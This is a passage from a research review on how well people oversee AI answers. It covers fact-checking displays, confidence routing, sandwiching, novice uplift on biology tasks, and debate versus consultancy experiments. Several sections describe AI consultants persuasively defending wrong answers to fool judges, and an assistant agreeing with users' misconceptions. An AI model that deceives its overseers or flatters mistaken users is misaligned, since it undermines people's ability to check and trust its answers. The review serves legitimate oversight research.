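|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help or passages | 61% | 49% | 71% | 62% |
| Sources only | 79% | 54% | 79% | 64% |
| Sources, reasoning and verdict | 87% | 43% | 86% | about 45% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | – | – |

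(In the first row, Jain and colleagues' participants could still search the web.)

The best display depends on *p*. With Jain and colleagues' figures, sources alone give higher overall accuracy than the fuller display when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. Between about 74% and 76%, the fuller display is best. Above that, people would do better to accept every verdict unread. Comparing passages with explanations in Si and colleagues' study gives limits of about 70% and 73%. So showing people an AI's reasoned verdict was the best choice only in a band two or three points wide. These limits are rough, because *a* and *b* would shift with *p*, and they rise if accepting a falsehood is worse than rejecting a truth.

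Jain and colleagues also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being right at least 80% of the time. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The group that saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on the AI when offered the bonus. People in this study took longer with every display than without one, and longest when they saw only the search results.

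### Letting the AI's confidence decide who judges

Jain and colleagues then combined people and the AI by routing, which means sending each sentence to whichever is more likely to be right. They used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the human raters' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain was 1.6 points because people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the sentences they decided, which made up 14.6% of the set.

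A further group of raters, who had quotes to help them, reached a majority accuracy of 84.5% on the 280 sentences. The combined system reached 91.3%, which is better than the AI or the people alone. This is one of few such results in a realistic task where the AI is the better judge overall.

Two features of the method probably inflate the result. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. They also let previous participants join the final group, so some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice.

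A third wave of experiments suggests that practice accounts for most of the improvement. Unaided raters from the same pool now scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing with these raters gave 90.3%, and adding quotes gave 90.5%, a negligible difference. On the 280 hard sentences, raters who saw everything the AI had produced, including its verdict and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly below the 74.1% of those who worked alone. The same help had been roughly neutral for beginners. Jain and colleagues conclude that a display that works for one group of raters may stop working for the same people later.

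Routing also has a serious limit for someone who wants to catch a confident AI's mistakes, because nobody reviews the sentences the AI is confident about. The published percentages imply that the AI misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and that it was confident about roughly 125 of those. Even if human raters had judged the 280 less confident sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

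*Beyond AI advice* tests another division of labour, which doesn't need a confidence score. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's verdict breaks the tie. The researchers reconstructed the results of this procedure from ten existing datasets, including judgments of news headlines and fake videos. The procedure beat showing people the AI's advice by 4.45 points on average, but it needed a second person for 22% to 49% of cases.

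The gain came from accepting more correct verdicts. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than showing people the advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. People who saw advice that contradicted their own judgment mostly kept their judgment. They adopted the advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. They relied on the advice too little, whereas Si and colleagues found that people relied on it too much. One plausible reason is that people who have already made a judgment are harder to persuade than people who read an explanation first.

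### When the source is in front of the reader

Two experiments from 2026 tested explanations on material where the evidence was close at hand, and they disagree about how much harm explanations do.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 162 members of the public facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three popular articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One, for example, placed a Scottish study in Canada. Participants checked the facts with the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs or an AI's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't correct. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but *a* and *b*, calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, differed a great deal.

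| What people had | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 0.98 | 0.41 |

People with explanations missed about three in five errors, and people with paragraphs missed about one in five. All three groups were more accurate than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. Readers of explanations rejected almost no right answers, so explanations would give the highest accuracy of the three if the AI were right on more than about 82% of the facts, and would keep beating acceptance of every answer until about 95%. The narrow band in the two earlier studies is therefore not a general rule, since it widens when people can reject obvious errors without also rejecting right answers. Explanations lowered accuracy most on answers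 that were lists or summaries. The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts such as a place name.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that explaining an AI's verdict or its uncertainty made no significant difference to how often people used its wrong verdicts. Their 208 participants judged the AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, with two evidence documents one click away in the same window. Participants who got an explanation of the verdict used wrong verdicts 39% of the time, compared with 32% for those who got an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% for those who got neither. Most people opened the documents, and participants named the evidence more often than anything else as a basis for their decisions.

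Warren and colleagues' experiment partly answers Si and colleagues. All its participants saw a verdict, so it could measure only the effect of adding an explanation. They also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, a cautious option that Si and colleagues' crowdworkers lacked. Still, the results suggest that an explanation does less harm when readers can easily compare it with its source. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones.

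### Questions that no single page can settle

Sources work so well in these studies partly because a layperson can easily check the claims against a quote. Jain and colleagues give an example similar to the sentences in their set, which says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. A layperson can tell whether a quote from a suitable web page supports or contradicts that. In the tool dealer's case, every quote could state the ordinary rule correctly and the reader would still not learn of the exception for merchants. Removing the AI's conclusion helps when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from its sources, but not when it has failed to look for the relevant ones.

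Whether routing helps also depends on the kind of question. It worked for Jain and colleagues because people were more accurate than the AI where the AI was unsure. When Xu and colleagues, a team that Jain also led, tried it on eight sets of tasks that included graduate-level science and long documents, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Unaided lay raters did worse than the AI even on the items where it was least confident. Sending such questions to laypeople therefore lowers accuracy unless there is another way to identify the ones they can answer. On the tests of spotting deception, the AI's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

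The results for two-sided explanations may be more relevant to expert reasoning, since they don't depend on finding a page that states the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested these explanations in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished secondary school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The researchers assumed that participants had no outside means of checking. The AI's solution was right on half of the problems.

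People who saw only the solution accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones, so they could hardly tell them apart. Adding an explanation in favour of the answer raised these figures to 74.0% and 58.0%. People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, the only result noticeably better than the bare solution on both measures. Overall accuracy was 53.8% with the solution alone, 58.3% with the explanation and 60.4% with arguments on both sides. With 25 people in each group, the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is only about one standard error, so the experiment needs repeating. Even if the drop is real, readers still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. At those rates, they would be less accurate than if they accepted every answer once the AI was right on more than about 62% of the problems.

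Training in the field doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 736 decisions by 46 physicians who assess skin conditions in their work. They had the help of an AI's answers and cited passages, but the invitation did not mention that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The help made the physicians more accurate but also led to false reliance. Jain and colleagues' raters, by contrast, knew that the quotes came from the web pages. A reader who has to judge the citations as well as the conclusion loses the main advantage that sources gave in the fact-checking experiments.

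## Non-experts working with an AI on expert questions

Participants in the fact-checking experiments could read what an AI had written but could not reply to it. In practice, people who use an AI on a hard question ask what a term means, challenge the answer or start again with different wording. They might learn more this way than from a fixed rationale, and might also notice when the AI's answers are inconsistent.

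### The sandwiching proposal

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study this kind of supervision while experts can still grade the results. Cotra gave the example of health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had been trained on a lot of medical text and could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had learned to continue text as some internet user might, so asking it a question did not reliably produce the best advice it could give. People who knew less medicine than the model needed a way to get that advice and to recognize when they had it.

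Cotra suggests choosing a task on which the model is more able than one group of people and less able than another. Researchers then look for methods that help the less able group reach the judgments the more able group would have made. A reader commented that the training process should involve no experts and no data from them, and Cotra endorsed this as a major goal. The restriction matters because nobody could supply such data for a system that knows more than every expert.

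Another comment compared the problem to drafting a contract when the business owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. To succeed at sandwiching, the pair would have to write a contract as good as one by an owner who was also an expert in contract law. The commenter thought people had faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution.

Sandwiching also stops working once a model surpasses all the experts, because nobody can then grade the result. Cotra argues that a method that has worked in several subjects, and for people at several levels of ability, would probably keep working when a model moves from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them. This is reasonable for a small step, but it is much weaker support for trusting the method with a model that is far ahead of the experts.

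### People, a model and the two together

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of the idea at the AI company Anthropic. They used four-option questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five, so even capable readers needed help.

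Participants could question an Anthropic chat assistant however they liked and could restart the conversation to clear its memory. The assistant made frequent mistakes. Existing answer keys took the place of experts.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method of prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
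| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Majority vote, people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Majority vote, people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

(The votes gave more weight to confident answers. The QuALITY estimate is for people with no time limit.)

People with the assistant scored higher than they did unassisted and higher than the model. If the deference baseline is the model's direct answer, they also scored about 18 points above it on both tasks. The freelancers who searched the web with GPT-4's answers in front of them never scored above their deference baseline.

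However, the people working alone had no web search, so the experiment doesn't compare working with an AI to answering unaided with search. Many MMLU questions come from practice exams, so a search engine would presumably have raised their 57.2% score considerably. The scores also come from only four people per task. The researchers hired five for each but excluded one from each group who did far better alone than the model did, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Excluding them is defensible in a test of people who know less than the model, but it removes the people the assistant was least likely to help.

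Participants wrote in their notes that, on MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and background before asking about the question itself, and one wrote that this avoided "get[ting] primed into believing false answers". They also asked the assistant about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting in between, to see whether it contradicted itself. On QuALITY, the most reliable method was to ask for a quotation from the story and then look it up.

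These methods did not stop people from becoming too confident on MMLU. Their average confidence was 54% when they worked alone, slightly below their accuracy, and 80% when they worked with the assistant, slightly above their accuracy with it. The majority vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions and was right on 81% of those, so about 16 of its 22 wrong answers had the highest possible confidence.

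Bowman and colleagues do not present the method as good enough for overseeing stronger systems. One limit is that they showed participants the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it. Participants seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

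Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations and found that longer ones on MMLU were associated with lower accuracy. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In data from a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who restarted the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. There was no such relationship on QuALITY in either dataset.

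Recchia and colleagues suggest that the MMLU participants may have gained mainly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the others. That strategy would let a person and a model together beat either alone, even if the person could not tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. But the link between longer conversations and lower accuracy is weak evidence for this explanation, because even people who were excellent at questioning an AI would talk longest about the hardest questions and get more of those wrong.

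The scores offer another test. Suppose that people know the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guess blindly at the rest. A score of 57.2% with four options then implies that *k* is about 0.43. If they keep those answers and accept the model's direct answer everywhere else, and the model is right 57.2% of the time there too, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

After cross-examining the assistant, the participants scored 75.4% on MMLU, almost exactly what this simple rule predicts. On QuALITY, the rule predicts 72%, about five points below the observed 76.8%. A higher score is expected there because participants could check the assistant's quotations against the story, but with four people and 100 questions, the difference could also be chance. The rule is also crude, since the assistant was probably less accurate on questions that people didn't know, in which case the participants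 must have contributed something themselves.

Pooling four people's MMLU answers by vote added 8.8 points when they worked alone but only 2.6 when they had the assistant. The smaller gain is also consistent with people starting to share the model's mistakes. But on QuALITY, pooling added 9.2 points when people had the assistant.

If people follow this rule, they outscore the model by the share of questions that they know and it gets wrong. That share is *k*(1 − *p*), where *k* is the share of questions people know and *p* is the model's accuracy, assuming the model is wrong as often on the questions people know as on the rest.

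| Model's accuracy (*p*) | Lead if people know 43% | Lead if people know 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 18 points | 4 points |
| 75% | 11 points | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 4 points | 1 point |
| 98% | 1 point | 0.2 points |

The advantage therefore shrinks as models learn more, and it is small from the start on questions outside people's field. Even these figures overstate it, because a model is likely to learn widely known facts early, and those are the facts that laypeople know. The table also leaves out cases where people wrongly think they know the answer. Suppose they know 43% of the answers and mistakenly think they know another 5%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they would gain about two percentage points by correcting its errors but lose nearly five by overruling its correct answers.

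### Biology novices with and without AI

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared people who had only the internet with people who could also use several leading AI models from 2025 as much as they liked. The internet-only group had AI summaries in search results switched off. Participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on eight sets of hard questions and computer-based tasks, with time limits from an hour and a half to 13 hours.

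After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. The researchers describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, and they label its interval (2.63 to 6.87) as an odds-ratio interval. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, which is close to the reported result. Multiplying the accuracy itself by 4.16 would give 21%. The AI group was closer to 3.4 times as accurate, which is still a large gain.

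The gap in Zhang and colleagues' study is much larger than the one in Recchia and colleagues' trial, where participants who read GPT-4's output scored about the same as those who searched unaided. Question format probably explains part of this, since the searchers in that trial had only two options to choose from. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions asked people to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten, so random guessing and, evidently, searching in an unfamiliar field both earned almost nothing.

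Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had experts' scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices were allowed at least 90 minutes. The result shows that AI can make up for a lack of training, but not that assisted novices would beat experts if both had the same time.

The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one test, AI alone scored 49% and assisted novices scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people were not getting the best results they could from the models. The novices may have failed to elicit good answers, because they asked badly or chose a weaker model, or they may have received good answers and failed to recognise them.

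Novices' failure to elicit good answers from the models probably isn't the whole explanation. On most of the tests, the researchers had obtained the models' own scores just by giving them the questions, which a novice could also have done. About 80% of assisted novices asked the AI for direct answers to key questions, but 83% tried to verify what it told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score better. It looks as though the novices couldn't judge the AI's answers and relied on them too little.

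When every statement in an answer has to be right, even a little second-guessing can spoil many answers. If an AI answers half of a set of six-statement questions perfectly, and a reader wrongly changes 5% of its correct verdicts, only about 37% of the answers will still be perfect, before counting any mistakes the reader fixes. The available results don't show how much of the gap came from such changes and how much from using weaker models. The researchers logged most of the conversations, so someone could count how often the AI gave the right answer but the novice submitted a different one.

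Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception. Assisted novices scored 27.8% on it, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. But the test used only 18 questions, so the difference is little more than one question. A few participants had also found questions from this benchmark posted online.

On one of the eight tests, AI gave no benefit. Participants with only the internet scored 58.2% and those with AI scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper most relevant to this task, and suspect this removed the need to find information. If they are right, much of the AI's value on the other tests came from finding material that a novice couldn't.

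The samples were small. Ten people without a science background answered nearly all of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical training usually did one longer task each, either with or without AI. The first group's averages are steadier because its members answered many questions, but their habits with AI may not be typical.

### A laboratory trial with a smaller effect

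AI helped less when novices had to carry out practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use the internet with or without AI. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

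That comparison included only nine successes in total, so it could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. The researchers therefore pooled results from all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate stages. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but even the top of the interval is below the roughly 3.4-fold rise in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured on written and computer-based work.

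The two studies had different participants and tasks, so comparing them can't show what caused the difference in results. One likely reason is that a person can copy a correct answer from an AI without understanding it, but can't copy manual skill. Hong and colleagues also report that participants had difficulty getting accurate answers specific to their tasks. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People doing practical work eventually find out that advice was bad because the work fails, but they can give a wrong answer on a written test without noticing.

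### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

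Overall, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points lower than if they had accepted all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Non-experts answering expert questions are usually in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews, since they are not good at the task themselves.

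This also helps to reconcile the results of Bowman and colleagues with those of Zhang and colleagues. On MMLU, the 2022 assistant was no more accurate than the people using it, and together they did better than either alone. The biology novices were far less accurate than their AI models, and usually scored lower when using them than the models did alone. QuALITY fits this explanation less well, since the model scored ten points higher than the readers and they still improved on it, but those readers had the story in front of them.

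The 2024 review mostly covered older kinds of AI that can't hold a conversation. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. As of October 2026, it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, but the two reviews agree closely and share almost no studies.

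Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the newer one, people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. That is compatible with the fact-checking experiments, where an explanation raised overall accuracy but left people worse off when the AI was wrong. Gains were also larger when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task, though neither review can show that these features caused the difference.

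### Why a conversation differs from a fixed answer

Averages of this kind mix conversations with one-way advice, and there is evidence that the two work differently. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, which people worked on first alone and then while chatting with one of two AI models. Alone, people scored 55.5%, GPT-4o scored 71% and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 39%. Chatting raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 points with the small model, even though the small model was much less accurate than they were.

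People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. The estimated gain would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 69%. People can't achieve this by answering what they know and deferring to the AI on the rest, because the AI's answers to these questions are wrong.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to data that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. The data came from 1,621 people who answered questions either alone or with fixed advice and an explanation from an AI. On every item the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people working alone.

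A reader given a fixed answer can accept it, reject it or look elsewhere. In a conversation, the person can ask the AI for a definition or a formula rather than a verdict, work through the steps and notice where they fail. The AI may also give a different answer when asked again. In Recchia and colleagues' conversation experiment, this accounted for some of the cases in which the model was wrong at first but the person ended up with the right answer. Likewise, an AI may have been able to solve some of the questions it "could not solve alone" if they had been phrased differently.

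The two datasets used different tasks and different AI systems, and people weren't randomly assigned to chat or to fixed advice. The questions were also partly within people's reach, since they got more than half of them right by themselves. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study also had a conversation with a model, but about questions chosen to be hard without specialist knowledge, and most still ended up wrong when the model's initial answer was wrong. So conversation probably helps most when the person can follow the reasoning, which a layperson often can't do with an expert question.

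Skill at working with an AI also seems partly separate from skill at answering the questions alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate a correlation of only 0.34 between the two. People whose messages took account of what the AI knew and didn't know tended to do better with it, but no better alone. Choosing overseers by their test scores could therefore miss some of the best.

Conversation also creates a risk that a fixed answer doesn't, because a person with a wrong idea can talk the assistant into agreeing and then take the agreement as confirmation. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study found that their assistant readily accepted corrections. This helped when they had caught a real mistake, but the assistant also accepted their misunderstandings.

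## Judging an argued answer without search

People who chat with an AI about a question often know part of the answer already, so it is hard to tell how much of their score comes from judging what the AI wrote. Several research teams have avoided this problem by asking judges about a text that the adviser has read but they haven't. The judges have no search engine and little to go on besides the adviser's argument, so these experiments come close to isolating how the argument affects the reader.

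Most of these experiments use the harder questions from QuALITY, the set of story questions used in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. The researchers keep two options for each question, the right answer and a wrong one that earlier readers found tempting. An adviser who has the whole story argues for one option and quotes short passages. The judge reads the argument, can sometimes ask questions, and picks an answer. In the later experiments, software confirms that each quotation comes from the story. The judge can therefore trust the quoted words but can't tell what the adviser left out. In Goldman's terms, the judge can confirm some of the premises but can't look for defeaters.

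### Quotations helped and arguments did not

The first results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong options in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their option, five times as large if the option was wrong. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds for each question. They could see the story but only had time to skim it.

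One question asked what showed the humility of Si, a space pilot. The right answer was that he didn't realise people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted three genuine passages, which show that Si did not care for a high standard of living and would have preferred something "more tangible" than a watch. The passages make him look unpretentious, which a judge in a hurry could easily take for proof.

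On about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations as well, and 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments. The order was the same on the other questions. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

The arguments might have failed because neither writer answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% with the arguments and rebuttals as well, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were fairly sure, the share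 of wrong answers was almost the same with arguments (13.3%) as without (13.7%).

### Stronger advisers

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judges and used better advocates. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, and randomly assigned the answer each consultant had to defend. Judges could question the advisers for as long as they wanted, but continuing slightly reduced their score.

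Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges were right about equally often in debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). The consultancy results differed greatly depending on which answer the adviser defended.

| Consultant | Judge's accuracy, right answer defended | Judge's accuracy, wrong answer defended | Overall |
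|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 80% |

(The 88% follows from the other two human figures if half the consultants defended the right answer.)

Human and AI consultants differ by six points overall, which is less than one standard error, but by 27 points on wrong answers, which is roughly three standard errors. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in 2023, and they sometimes caught it when it argued badly for the wrong side. The student debaters fooled the judges 40% of the time.

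Judges in human consultancy picked the right answer three times out of four, but the probabilities they gave were slightly less useful than a constant 50%. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round, so a judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. The average was −1.24 in human consultancy, of which the length penalty explains only 0.15 to 0.20, and −0.89 in human debate. Judges who are usually right can still average below −1 because the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Putting 95% on the wrong answer scores −4.3, while putting 95% on the right one scores −0.07.

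AI advisers had improved by 2024, when Khan, Hughes and colleagues published *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used GPT-4-Turbo to write 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the most persuasive. Human judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two options scored 60%, but on a different, smaller set of questions.

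Khan and colleagues then varied the advisers' skill by changing the model and the number of versions of each argument it could choose from, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. The researchers suggest that training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so choosing the most persuasive version mostly improved their case for wrong ones. In a debate, the opponent also becomes more persuasive.

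There is less evidence that this happens to human judges. When Khan and colleagues gave human judges two models weaker than GPT-4-Turbo as advisers, the judges did less well in debates, as expected. In consultancy, the gap between their accuracy on right and wrong answers was smaller than with GPT-4-Turbo, so the weaker consultants swayed them less. This does not show that people become less accurate overall as consultants improve, because more persuasive consultants also convince people of right answers more often.

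Judges rarely erred by believing an adviser without evidence. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge had gone wrong. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the important evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. The judge had gone along with the adviser despite having no plausible evidence in only 14%. The adviser quoted accurately but chose which passages to quote, so a judge who asked for contrary passages and received none couldn't tell whether any existed.

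### How much of the gain comes from arguing

People in the debate condition also saw passages from the story, so debate may not account for the whole rise from 60% to 88%. Khan and colleagues tested AI judges on quotations alone, arguments alone and both together. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. Nobody ran the quotations-only test on the human judges, but a good part of their gain may have come from the quotations, given the results of Parrish and colleagues and those of the fact-checkers who did best with sources and no verdict.

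Judges seem to benefit more from seeing both sides than from the back-and-forth between debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer. On questions they classed as easy, accuracy was 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Seeing the other side produced nearly all of debate's advantage on the easy questions and about 60% of it on the hard ones. These were AI judges, but Khan and colleagues also found that human judges did no better in debates when they could question the debaters.

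### Human judges since 2025

Newer studies have replaced the hidden story with factual claims on which judges already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AIs, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

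The experiment by Carro and colleagues followed the same pattern. Its published percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group happened to start at 41.3%, well below chance, so random guessing alone would have raised it to 50%. The debate group finished at 57.6% and the consultancy group at 48.8%, a gap of about 1.2 standard errors. Rahman and colleagues' result is therefore better supported, and it concerns a subject on which most people had already read a great deal.

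Carro and colleagues also found that accuracy rose to 65.3% when they pooled several human judges' verdicts after a debate and gave confident ones more weight. Letting the judges discuss the question among themselves did not improve accuracy.

With human judges, debate has beaten consultancy both on questions about stories hidden from the judges and on disputed facts, and consultancy did not help with the disputed facts. Whether this extends to expert reasoning is unclear. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two AIs debating surgery before a layperson would usually meet this condition, but the layperson would also have to follow the dispute.

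### Advisers who are wrong half the time

In all the human consultancies above, the researchers assigned the adviser's answer, and about half of the assigned answers were wrong, so a judge who always deferred would have been right only about half the time. Deference is much harder to beat when advisers choose which answer to argue for and are usually right. The judges who faced human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment had an *a* of about 0.88 and a *b* of 0.60. The formula from the first section gives their accuracy with advisers of different reliability.

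| Share of advisers who are right | Judge's accuracy | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 75% | 81% | 75% |
| 88% | 85% | 88% |
| 95% | 87% | 95% |

These judges would break even with an adviser who was right about 83% of the time. That estimate is generous to the judges, because an adviser that chooses freely is wrong mostly on hard questions, while an assigned adviser is wrong as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

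Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two arrangements directly, using AI models as judges and nine sets of questions, including some on hidden texts, mathematics and graduate-level science. When the advisers were assigned answers to argue for, debate beat consultancy on every set. Judges who saw a debate did clearly better than judges with no adviser only when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all.

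The open consultancy results include only sessions in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen anyway. The consultant's own choice was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the questions without a hidden text, and 71% of those with images. Judges were about equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. A judge like this who accepts 90% of answers, whether right or wrong, would score 50% in ordinary consultancy and 80% with a consultant who is right 88% of the time, a 30-point gain that reflects no ability to judge.

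Kenton and colleagues also tried open debate, in which one AI defends its own choice and another opposes it. Judges rejected far more of the wrong choices than in open consultancy, but also somewhat more of the right ones. On the hidden texts, judges were less accurate overall than in open consultancy.

### Which baseline is fair

These results bear on a dispute about which baseline debate should be compared with. Kenton and colleagues concede that ordinary consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because its adviser is wrong half the time. Sudhir and colleagues criticised consultancy as a benchmark in 2025 and, according to Recchia and colleagues, proposed measuring how much an oversight method favours truth-telling over deception.

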